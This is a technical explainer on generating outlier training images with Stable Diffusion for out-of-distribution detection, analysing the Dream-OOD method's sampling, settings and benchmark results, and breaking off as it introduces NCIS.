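# Generating outlier training images with text-to-image diffusion models

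## Background: outlier exposure and text-to-image diffusion

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that fall outside the classes and kind of data a machine-learning model was trained on. Inputs that do belong are in-distribution (ID). One way to improve detection in an image classifier is to add outliers, pictures that belong to none of its classes, to the training data and penalise the network for treating them like the other pictures. Good collections of outliers take work to assemble, and since 2023 several groups have instead generated them with text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written description into a picture. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presented the first of these systems, Dream-OOD.

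### Confident answers on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier for $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers for each image, the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, leaving none for "none of these". An even spread over the classes would do little harm, because a low top probability is a warning, but the spread is often far from even. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a network trained on driving scenes labeling a moose as a familiar road object with high confidence.

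The cause lies in the training objective. Standard training minimises the average error on the training images and, as Du (2025) explains in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, assumes that later inputs will come from the same distribution. No part of the objective depends on how the network behaves elsewhere. The boundary between cars and stop signs therefore extends into regions with no training data, and the network confidently labels any input far on the car side as a car, whatever the image shows.

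Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a strong version of this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If we multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, then beyond some point $\alpha x$ stays within a single region, where the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$. If no two classes share the same linear part, then in almost every direction the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and the largest softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem does not directly cover photographs, as Hein and colleagues note, because pixel values have an upper limit. But it does show that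 confidence need not fall with distance from the training data.

### Scores, thresholds and measures

A detector adds a score and a threshold to the classifier. If an image scores above the threshold, the system accepts the classifier's answer. If not, the system abstains, and can hand the image to a person or use a cautious default. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, which is subject to the overconfidence just described.

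Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Ordinary training raises the logit of the correct class, so it tends to lower the energy of ID images. Suppose one image has logits 10, 2 and 1, and another has 5, −3 and −4. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, which are the same for both images, so it gives both a top probability of 99.95%. Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, so the two images have different energies, about −10 and −5. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Detectors usually use the negative energy, so that a higher score means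 "more like ID".

The difficulty of the task depends on how similar the OOD images are to the known classes. Near-OOD images closely resemble those classes. For example, CIFAR-10 has a truck class, so a "pickup truck" from the related CIFAR-100 dataset is near-OOD. Far-OOD images are clearly different, such as house numbers when the known classes are animals and vehicles. There is no sharp boundary between the two groups.

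The two most common measures are FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With 1,000 ID images and 200 OOD images, the detector accepts 950 ID images, and if it also accepts 60 OOD images, FPR95 is 30%. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so guessing gives 50%. If three ID images score 9, 7 and 4 and two OOD images score 5 and 2, the ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and AUROC is 83%.

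Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count OOD images as the positives. Their FPR95 is therefore the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of the outliers, and it is not comparable with the FPR95 figures in the diffusion papers. AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive.

### Outlier exposure and its supply problem

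Outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in that paper, trains a classifier on auxiliary outliers alongside its normal data. The objective has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability. The second is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all $K$ classes, so it trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on the outliers. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments.

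The auxiliary outliers don't have to come from the same source as the OOD images the classifier later encounters. Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection scraped from the web, as outliers for their CIFAR classifiers and tested on other datasets. Outlier exposure raised average AUROC from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100 and from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10. A house-number classifier also got better at rejecting emojis, even though its only auxiliary outliers were natural photographs.

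The choice of outliers matters a good deal, though. ID images with added noise failed as outliers because the network memorised the noise pattern and learned nothing that generalised. More varied outliers helped. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from 10 classes of CIFAR-100 reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 78.5%; with 30 classes it reached 85.1%, and further classes added little. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as the full set. Closeness to the ID data had mixed effects, as giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest test images but slightly worsened detection of plain noise.

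Building such a collection by hand is laborious because every image that shows a known class has to be removed, or training will make the network less confident in correct answers. The Dream-OOD paper, by Du and colleagues, gives this cleaning as a main reason to generate the images automatically. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024), which presents a system called NCIS, adds that in many fields it is impossible to obtain a large, varied and relevant collection. It also points out that outlier exposure helps less when the auxiliary images are far from the OOD images the detector will encounter.

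Researchers tried to generate outliers before diffusion models were available. In 2018 Kimin Lee and others trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, to make examples near the classifier's decision boundary. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran that code on CIFAR-10, the GAN images raised AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real outliers raised it to 97.2%. VOS generates outliers in feature space instead of as images, using the vectors that the classifier computes just before its last layer. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, draws samples, and keeps those whose probability density falls below a small cutoff. NPOS, which Leitian Tao and others published in 2023, drops the Gaussian assumption. It selects training features with a large k-NN distance, meaning that even their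 $k$-th nearest neighbour is far away, and samples new points around them. Both methods take little compute, but nobody can tell by looking at a feature vector whether it is an outlier, and the earlier layers of the network can't learn from it because it contains no pixels.

### How a text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the outlier systems build on Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model of the type that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) developed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Such a model works on a compressed version of the image. An encoder network shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers, the latent $z_0$, and a decoder turns a latent back into pixels in one pass. Reducing each side by a factor of 8 turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 positions, so every later step takes far less computation.

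Training starts by spoiling latents with noise. In the notation of Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, carried over to latents, the noisy version at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.99$ the latent keeps 99.5% of its original amplitude, with noise at a tenth of full strength. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$ the proportions are reversed.

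A network $\epsilon_\theta$ then learns to predict the noise from the noisy latent, the step number and a description $c$, by minimising the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

Substituting the predicted noise into the equation for $z_t$ and solving for $z_0$ gives an estimate of the clean latent, $z_0 \approx (z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, computes this estimate, moves to a slightly less noisy latent consistent with it, and repeats. The decoder then turns the final latent into an image. Doorenbos and colleagues use 50 sampling steps per outlier.

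The description reaches the noise-predicting network through a text encoder. The software splits a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a jellyfish" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called a token embedding, for each one. The text encoder processes the whole sequence of embeddings, and the network uses the encoder's output through cross-attention. At each position in the latent, the network computes how relevant each token is and averages the encoder's output vectors, weighted by relevance.

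The vector in the place of "jellyfish" does not have to be the embedding of a real word. The model will generate an image from any vector with the right number of dimensions. Du and colleagues observe about Dream-OOD that outliers near the edge of a known class are hard to describe in words. A vector close to the embedding of "jellyfish" can represent such an outlier without naming it.

Sampling normally also involves classifier-free guidance, a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, that makes the picture follow the description more strongly. During training, the description gives way to an empty token $\varnothing$ in a random share of the examples, so one network learns to predict noise both with and without a description. At each sampling step the two predictions combine:

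$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)$$

With $w = 0$ this is the ordinary prediction for the description. A larger $w$ exaggerates whatever difference the description makes. If at one position the network predicts 0.5 with the description and 0.3 without it, $w = 2$ gives $3 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.9$. Many texts, including *Generative Models* (2026), write the same rule with a scale $s = 1 + w$, so that 0 ignores the description and values above 1 push away from the prediction made without it. Strong guidance makes the samples less varied, because they cluster around the most typical pictures for the prompt. This is a drawback for outlier generation, given how much Hendrycks and colleagues gained from varied outliers.

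Classifier-free guidance replaced an older method that steered each denoising step with the gradient of a separate classifier. GOOD also uses classifier gradients, but to push the image away from the known classes.

### The training loss that the systems share

Once the outlier images exist, Dream-OOD, NCIS, GOOD and a fourth system, BOOD, all train the detector with the same loss, taken from VOS:

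$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\left[-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E(x))}}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\left[-\log\frac{e^{\phi(E(x))}}{1+e^{\phi(E(x))}}\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on the labelled ID images and keeps the classifier accurate on its original task. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}$ is a logistic loss, the standard loss for yes-or-no questions, applied here to whether an image is ID. The function $\phi$ is a small three-layer neural network that takes the energy of an image and returns one number. The fraction in the second term is the estimated probability that the image is ID, and the fraction in the first term is the estimated probability that it is not. The first term therefore penalises outliers that the detector scores as ID, and the second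 penalises ID images that it scores as outliers. If $\phi$ returns 2, the estimated probability of ID is 88%, which gives a loss of 0.13 for a real ID image and 2.13 for an outlier.

The weight $\beta$ balances classifying well against separating outliers. Dream-OOD sets it to 1.0 for ImageNet-100 and 2.5 for CIFAR-100, and its detection gets worse when the weight is too large. At test time, the output of $\phi$ is the score.

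Since $\phi$ receives only the energy, it ranks images just as the energy does wherever it rises or falls steadily with energy. The benefit of training must then come from changes in the classifier, whose weights the loss also adjusts. The earlier energy-based training of Liu and colleagues had the same aim but used two hand-set margins, one for the energy of ID images and one for that of outliers, which the logistic form does not need.

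The papers use different signs in the loss. VOS writes $-\phi$ where the later papers write $\phi$, but this makes no practical difference because a learned function can absorb a minus sign. The verbal descriptions are more confusing. Doorenbos and colleagues state that the loss encourages higher energy for ID images, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found and intended. Gao and colleagues describe the small network as predicting how likely an image is to be OOD, although their formula rewards high outputs on ID images. The formula requires only that $\phi(E(x))$ be high for ID images and low for outliers, so either group could have the higher energy.

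### The standard test beds

Two ID datasets are common in this literature. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 classes. ImageNet-100 consists of 100 classes that the Dream-OOD team drew at random from ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its images have far higher resolution, so it is the more natural test for photo-realistic outliers. Both Dream-OOD and NCIS train a ResNet-34, a mid-sized image classifier, on each dataset. They report its accuracy on the known classes alongside FPR95 and AUROC, because better detection would be less useful if classification accuracy fell.

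| ID data | OOD test set | Contents | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | House numbers | Far |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365, LSUN, iSUN | Scenes | Far |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | Surfaces and abstract patterns | Far |
| ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist | 110 classes of plants | Far |
| ImageNet-100 | SUN, Places | 50 categories from each collection | Far |
| ImageNet-100 | Textures | Surfaces and abstract patterns | Far |
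| ImageNet data | NINCO | Objects outside ImageNet-1K, checked by hand | Near |
| ImageNet data | SSB-hard | Classes similar to those of ImageNet-1K | Near |

The far-OOD sets for ImageNet-100 are subsets chosen to avoid all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, except for Textures, which is used whole because it shares no categories with ImageNet-1K. Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") in 2023 after finding objects from known classes in OOD test sets commonly used at the time. SSB-hard is the difficult part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and takes its classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. A detector can do well on plants and textures by using general differences in appearance from its training data, but on NINCO and SSB-hard it has to distinguish one kind of object from another.

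## Dream-OOD: sampling unlikely embeddings and decoding them into images

A user can get pictures of a known class from a text-to-image model by typing the class name into a prompt, but cannot do the same for everything outside the known classes. Du and colleagues, who built Dream-OOD, note that there are far too many possible outliers to list. The borderline cases, which are the hardest to describe, are also the most useful for training a classifier, according to Yifei Ming, Ying Fan and Yixuan Li's earlier work on choosing outliers (2022).

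Dream-OOD first learns to represent the training images as vectors in the same space as the token embeddings of their class names. It then picks a point in a sparsely populated part of that space and gives it to Stable Diffusion in place of the class name. The diffusion model needs no retraining, and the only inputs are the labelled ID images and their class names.

### Aligning images with class names

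An encoder network $h_\theta$ turns an image $x$ into a vector with as many dimensions as a token embedding, which is 768 in the version of Stable Diffusion that Dream-OOD uses. Dividing this vector by its own length gives $z = h_\theta(x)/\|h_\theta(x)\|$, a point on a sphere of radius 1. The token embedding of class $y$, written $\mathcal{T}(y)$, stays fixed, and only the encoder learns. For $K$ classes, its training loss is

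$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\left[-\log\frac{\exp(\mathcal{T}(y)\cdot z/t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\mathcal{T}(y_j)\cdot z/t)}\right]$$

This is the usual cross-entropy with dot products in place of the logits. The temperature $t$, which Du and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much differences between dot products affect the loss. For example, with two classes, an image might have a dot product of 0.9 with the embedding of its own class and 0.6 with the other. Dividing by $t = 0.1$ gives 9 and 6, so the correct class gets a probability of 95% and the loss is 0.05. At $t = 1$, the probability would be only 57% and the loss 0.55.

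The loss falls fastest when the image vector $z$ moves in the direction $\mathcal{T}(y) - \sum_j p_j \mathcal{T}(y_j)$, where $p_j$ is the probability that the softmax currently gives to class $j$. Each training step therefore moves $z$ towards the embedding of its own class name and away from a weighted average of the embeddings of all the class names. Images of the same class end up in a cluster associated with their class name. Du and colleagues call the result a text-conditioned latent space, and their two-dimensional plot of it shows compact, well-separated clusters.

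They also give the loss a probabilistic reading, based on the von Mises-Fisher distribution. This distribution is the counterpart of a round Gaussian for vectors of length 1. Its density at $z$ is

$$p(z) = Z_m(\kappa)\,\exp(\kappa\,\mu\cdot z)$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the cluster, $\kappa$ sets how tightly the cluster gathers around it, and $Z_m(\kappa)$ makes the total probability equal to 1 in $m$ dimensions. Suppose each class has its own centre, all classes share one $\kappa$, and all are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $z$ belongs to class $c$ is then

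$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\,\mu_c\cdot z)}{\sum_j \exp(\kappa\,\mu_j\cdot z)}$$

The factor $Z_m(\kappa)$ cancels, leaving the fraction inside the loss, with $\mu_c = \mathcal{T}(c)$ and $\kappa = 1/t = 10$. Lowering the loss raises the probability that this model assigns to the correct labels.

The loss matches the von Mises-Fisher formula only loosely. The formula requires centres of length 1, while the loss uses token embeddings at whatever length the text encoder gives them. A concentration of $\kappa = 10$ is also very weak in $m = 768$ dimensions. In a true von Mises-Fisher distribution with these values, the average cosine between a vector and the centre is only about $10/768 = 0.013$, so the points would spread over nearly the whole sphere. The tight clusters must come from training, which keeps rewarding a wider gap between the correct class and the others.

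### Choosing anchors and drawing candidates

Dream-OOD next uses the NPOS procedure to find places in this space where training images are rare. *Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023), which introduced NPOS, interprets the procedure as rejection sampling, which means drawing many candidates from a simple distribution and keeping only those that meet some criterion. NPOS does not require an assumed distribution, so the remaining steps do not use the von Mises-Fisher model.

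If $Z$ is the set of all training vectors, and k-NN distance means the distance to the $k$-th nearest of them, sampling has four steps:

1. Compute the k-NN distance of every training vector.
2. Choose vectors with a large k-NN distance as anchors. They probably lie at the edge of the data.
3. Around an anchor $z_i$, draw a set of candidates $v = z_i + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension.
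4. Compute the k-NN distance of each candidate to $Z$, and keep the candidate with the largest.

A two-dimensional example shows the steps at work. Take five training vectors on the unit circle, at angles of 0°, 4°, 6°, 10° and 30°, and let $k = 2$. Their distances to the second-nearest neighbour are 0.10, 0.07, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.42. The vector at 30°, with coordinates (0.87, 0.50), has by far the largest and becomes the anchor. Suppose the random draws around it give three candidates:

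| Candidate | Coordinates | Distance to second-nearest training vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.97, 0.35) | 0.18 |
| B | (0.77, 0.55) | 0.43 |
| C | (0.92, 0.70) | 0.53 |

Candidate A has moved back towards the other four vectors. Candidate C has moved away from all five, so Dream-OOD keeps it.

For ImageNet-100, which has roughly 1,300 training images per class, the best value of $k$ was 300. A large $k$ helps keep small groups of similar outliers from looking typical. If the dataset contained five near-identical photographs of an unusual jellyfish, each would have four close neighbours and would look typical at $k = 2$, but its 300th neighbour would still be far away.

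### From the vector to a picture

Training vectors have length 1, but token embeddings have a different length, so Dream-OOD multiplies the kept vector $v$ by the length of the original class's token embedding. If that length were 0.5, candidate C would become (0.46, 0.35).

The software then takes a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a jellyfish" and replaces only the embedding of "jellyfish" with the new vector. Text encoding and denoising run as usual.

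Du and colleagues state that Dream-OOD assumes the further a vector lies from the training vectors, the more the picture will differ in meaning from the training images. This is plausible, but nothing in the training enforces it. The encoder was trained to place real photographs relative to the class names, but the text encoder and diffusion model that decode the new vector were not part of that training. A vector can therefore lie far from every training image and still decode into an ordinary jellyfish, a mismatch that NCIS was designed to remove. The filter in step 4 compares only vectors, and Dream-OOD does not check the finished picture.

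The main evidence for the assumption is visual. Du and colleagues show images for the classes jellyfish, ladybug, beaver, apron and strawberry at increasing values of $\sigma^2$. The images stay close to the class at low values, drift away from it as the value rises, and are far-OOD at 0.2. Du and colleagues prefer 0.03, which they call mild.

### How far the noise moves a vector

Whether 0.03 is mild depends on whether it is the variance or the standard deviation of the noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $m$ dimensions has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{m}$. If 0.03 is the variance, the length in 768 dimensions is $\sqrt{768 \times 0.03} = 4.8$, almost five times the length of the anchor. If it is the standard deviation, the length is $0.03 \times \sqrt{768} = 0.83$, a little less than the anchor's length.

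In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the angle between the anchor and the noisy vector is close to the arctangent of the noise length. The two readings then give very different pictures of the same settings:

| Value | Noise length if a variance | Angle from anchor | Noise length if a standard deviation | Angle from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 70° | 0.28 | 15° |
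| 0.02 | 3.9 | 76° | 0.55 | 29° |
| 0.03 | 4.8 | 78° | 0.83 | 40° |
| 0.06 | 6.8 | 82° | 1.7 | 59° |
| 0.2 | 12.4 | 85° | 5.5 | 80° |

Du and colleagues call the number a variance throughout, but their results fit a standard deviation better. If it were a variance, 0.02 would already turn the vector 76° from its anchor, and raising the value to 0.2 would add only 9°. That would make it hard to explain how the pictures could change gradually from near the class to far from it. If it were a standard deviation, the angle would go from 29° to 80° over the same range.

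The smaller noise also makes the rescaling step easier to understand. Du and colleagues multiply $v$ by the length of the token embedding "to preserve the magnitude", which works only if the length of $v$ is near 1. Its length is about 1.3 with noise of length 0.83, but about 4.9 with noise of length 4.8, in which case the diffusion model would receive a vector almost five times as long as a real token embedding.

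An extension called Dream-ID also suggests that the noise value is not a variance. Du and colleagues pick anchors with a small k-NN distance instead of a large one, set the noise value to 0.01, and train on the resulting images under the anchor's own label. This raised ImageNet-100 accuracy from 87.28% to 88.46%. If 0.01 were a variance, the noise would be 2.8 times as long as the anchor, and the images would be unlikely to keep the anchor's class.

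The choice also decides how much the anchors matter. For any training vector $z$,

$$\|v - z\|^2 = \|z_i - z\|^2 + \|\varepsilon\|^2 + 2\,\varepsilon\cdot(z_i - z)$$

and the last term is small because the noise is nearly perpendicular to $z_i - z$. Suppose the anchor's k-NN distance is 0.5. With noise of length 0.83, the candidate's distance is about $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.69} = 0.97$, so the anchor's position and the noise both contribute. With noise of length 4.8, the distance is about 4.8 wherever the anchor lies, and the careful search for anchors would be almost pointless.

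The same formula shows that the filter in step 4 has less effect in 768 dimensions than the two-dimensional example suggests. On a plane, a random step can easily lead back into the data, as it did for candidate A, but in 768 dimensions nearly every step leads away from all the training vectors at once. With noise of length 0.83, the candidates around one anchor differ in k-NN distance by only a few percent, so the size of the noise largely determines how far out the final vector lies.

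### Results on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100

For each ID dataset, Du and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4 to generate 100,000 outliers, 1,000 per class. They then trained a ResNet-34 classifier on the ID images and the outliers for 100 epochs, with the shared loss from VOS, and repeated the experiment three times. The first table gives FPR95 for each OOD test set with ImageNet-100 as the ID dataset, followed by the averages. "Energy" is an ordinary classifier with the energy score. ReAct, a 2021 method, also uses an ordinary classifier, but caps unusually large activations inside the network before computing the score.

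| Method | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 32.50 | 50.80 | 47.60 | 63.80 | 48.68 | 89.46 | 87.64 |
| ReAct | 22.40 | 45.10 | 37.90 | 59.30 | 41.17 | 91.64 | 87.64 |
| VOS | 43.00 | 47.60 | 39.40 | 66.10 | 49.02 | 90.03 | 87.50 |
| NPOS | 53.84 | 59.66 | 53.54 | 8.98 | 44.00 | 89.04 | 85.37 |
| Dream-OOD | 24.10 | 39.87 | 36.88 | 53.99 | 38.76 | 92.02 | 87.54 |

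Dream-OOD has the best averages, and the classifier loses only 0.1 points of accuracy on the known classes. However, it beats ReAct by only 2.4 points of FPR95 and 0.4 points of AUROC, and its own AUROC varies by about 0.4 points between runs. ReAct also doesn't require outliers, whereas the full Dream-OOD pipeline took about 27 hours of computing, compared with 8 for an ordinary classifier.

Dream-OOD performs poorly on textures, accepting 54% of them as in-distribution, compared with 9% for NPOS. Its prompt describes a photo of an object, so the outliers are mostly pictures of objects, and a classifier may learn little from them about surfaces and patterns. NPOS works on feature vectors and doesn't have this bias.

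On CIFAR-100 the gain over an ordinary classifier is much larger:

| Method | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.90 | 82.05 | 81.75 | 73.55 | 78.70 | 80.19 | 77.07 | 79.04 |
| NPOS | 11.14 | 79.08 | 56.27 | 51.72 | 35.20 | 46.68 | 85.90 | 78.23 |
| Dream-OOD | 58.75 | 70.85 | 24.25 | 1.10 | 46.60 | 40.31 | 90.15 | 78.94 |

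Here Dream-OOD's lead over NPOS in FPR95 depends on one test set, iSUN, where its FPR95 is 1% and that of NPOS is 52%. Without iSUN, Dream-OOD's average FPR95 would be worse than that of NPOS, 50.1% to 45.4%, although it would keep a small lead in AUROC, 87.8% to 86.0%. Du and colleagues also trained a model on real outliers, and Dream-OOD did better than that model on FPR95 but slightly worse on AUROC.

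All nine test sets are far-OOD. The method is designed to generate outliers close to the known classes, which should help most with detecting near-OOD images, but these experiments do not test near-OOD detection.

*Dream-Box* (2025) extends the idea to object detectors, which locate and label several things in one picture. It generates outliers for individual objects instead of whole images. A detector trained on these outliers detects unknown objects about as well as the best conventional methods, and the user can look at the outliers used in training.

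### Sensitivity to the settings

Du and colleagues varied three settings on ImageNet-100, one at a time, and measured the average AUROC:

| Setting | Values tried | AUROC, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Noise value $\sigma^2$ | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2 | 91.76, 92.02, 91.77, 91.51, 91.03, 89.8 |
| Neighbour number $k$ | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 | 91.35, 91.71, 92.02, 91.3, 91.23 |
| Loss weight $\beta$ | 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 91.93, 92.02, 91.85, 91.89, 91.67 |

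The noise value has the largest effect. At 0.2, the AUROC is only 0.3 points higher than with the ordinary classifier and the energy score, so outliers that no longer resemble the known classes at all barely improve AUROC. Between 0.02 and 0.05, the results differ by at most half a point.

The method is somewhat sensitive to $k$, although Du and colleagues conclude that it is not. Changing $k$ from 300 to 500 lowers AUROC by 0.8 points, which is more than it varies across all the loss weights tested and twice the method's lead over ReAct. At $k = 100$ or $k = 400$, ReAct would have had the higher AUROC. All three sweeps peak at 92.02, the headline result, so that figure describes the best setting found. A user with a new dataset would have to find good values again, and might have no OOD test images to do it with.

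### Four simpler ways to make outliers

A fair question is whether the encoder, the anchors and the neighbour search are worth the trouble, since the same diffusion model can make unusual pictures by easier means. Du and colleagues tried four alternatives, each with the same number of images:

- **Gaussian noise.** They added random noise directly to the token embedding of a class name. The best value from a sweep between 0.01 and 0.10 was 0.03.
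- **Learned noise.** They trained the added noise to push the outliers away from the features of ID images.
- **Interpolation.** They mixed the embeddings of two class names, $\alpha\,\mathcal{T}(y_1) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{T}(y_2)$, and chose $\alpha = 0.5$ after trying values from 0.1 to 0.9.
- **Other class names.** They used the names of the 900 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in ImageNet-100.

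| Source of outliers | ImageNet-100: FPR95 | ImageNet-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 41.35 | 89.91 | 45.33 | 88.83 |
| Learned noise | 42.48 | 91.45 | 48.05 | 87.72 |
| Interpolation | 41.35 | 90.82 | 43.36 | 87.09 |
| Other class names | 43.55 | 87.84 | 49.89 | 85.87 |
| Dream-OOD | 38.76 | 92.02 | 40.31 | 90.15 |

Dream-OOD comes first in every column, and the generated images suggest why most of the alternatives did worse. Du and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to a token embedding tends to produce images that either show the known class or are very far from it. A token embedding is a single point for the whole class and carries no information about how the real images of that class are spread out, so noise around it can't be aimed at the edge of the data. Dream-OOD starts from an actual training image that already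 lies near that edge.

Learned noise has the opposite fault, because its training objective rewards distance from the ID features and does nothing to keep the outliers close. The resulting images bear no relation to the known classes. This hurts FPR95 more than AUROC on ImageNet-100, where learned noise comes within 0.6 points of Dream-OOD's AUROC but the classifier trained on it accepts almost 4% more of the outliers. Images that are nothing like the known classes may help the classifier rank inputs well overall but leave it weaker on difficult cases near the threshold. Distance from the classes can't be the whole explanation, however, because learned noise also beats Dream-OOD's far-away setting of 0.2, by 91.45 to 89.8.

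Interpolating halfway between two classes, such as "jellyfish" and "ladybug", usually produces an ordinary picture of a known class rather than a hybrid, as Jun Hao Liew and others had already observed in 2022. Training on these pictures as outliers then penalises the classifier for accepting images it should accept.

Generating outliers from other class names came last in all four columns. This is the most surprising result, because these outliers are by definition pictures of unknown objects and the method resembles ordinary outlier exposure. On ImageNet-100, its AUROC was lower than the 89.46% of the ordinary classifier with the energy score, although its FPR95 was better. A likely reason is that a plain name yields a typical picture of some other object, which the classifier can separate easily without learning more precise boundaries for its own classes.

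The style of the images may also matter. When Du and colleagues prompted the model with the names of known classes, it produced neat, centred objects that differed visibly from the photographs in ImageNet. Pictures prompted with other class names probably share this style. The classifier can then tell outliers from ID images by composition alone, which doesn't help it detect unknown objects in real photographs. The vectors in Dream-OOD come from real training images, and the pictures made by Dream-ID resemble the original data more closely than prompted ones.

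The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how much the careful sampling contributes. On ImageNet-100, the ordinary classifier with the energy score has an FPR95 of 48.68%. Outliers made with plain Gaussian noise lower it by 7.3 points, and Dream-OOD lowers it by 9.9. On CIFAR-100, the reductions are 34.9 and 39.9 points. By this measure, training on almost any images from the diffusion model provides roughly three quarters or more of the improvement. Careful sampling matters more for AUROC on ImageNet-100, where Gaussian noise adds less than half a point to the ordinary classifier and Dream-OOD adds 2.6.

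Interpolation's result is the hardest to explain. Its images mostly show known classes, yet it lowers FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 80.19% to 43.36%, which is most of the reduction Dream-OOD achieves. If outliers helped only by showing the classifier unfamiliar objects, these images should have made detection worse. Enough of them may lie outside the known classes to help, or the classifier may learn some general difference between generated and real images that also happens to separate the test sets from CIFAR-100.

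## NCIS: finding the edge of a class inside the diffusion model's own space

Dream-OOD uses one network to determine which vectors are unusual and another to turn them into pictures, but nothing in training aligns the two. As a result, pictures of a known class can end up among the outliers, and a vector from the middle of a class's cluster can decode into something else. Doorenbos and colleagues designed NCIS (Non-Linear Class-wise Invariant Sampling) to fix this mismatch.

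Doorenbos and colleagues also object that Dream-OOD fits a round Gaussian to each class, although nobody has shown that the vectors that produce a class in Stable Diffusion form a round cluster. The objection is only partly fair. Dream-OOD's sampler assumes no shape, but it adds round noise, so the candidates spread equally in all directions even if the class is long and thin or curved.

NCIS addresses each problem. It uses the diffusion model itself to represent the training images as vectors, and it learns the shape of each class before looking for its edge.

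### Embedding an image with the diffusion model

For a training image $x$ of class $y$, NCIS looks for the vector $e$ that best helps Stable Diffusion reproduce the image:

$$\arg\min_{e}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, e)\big\|^2 + R(e, e_y)$$

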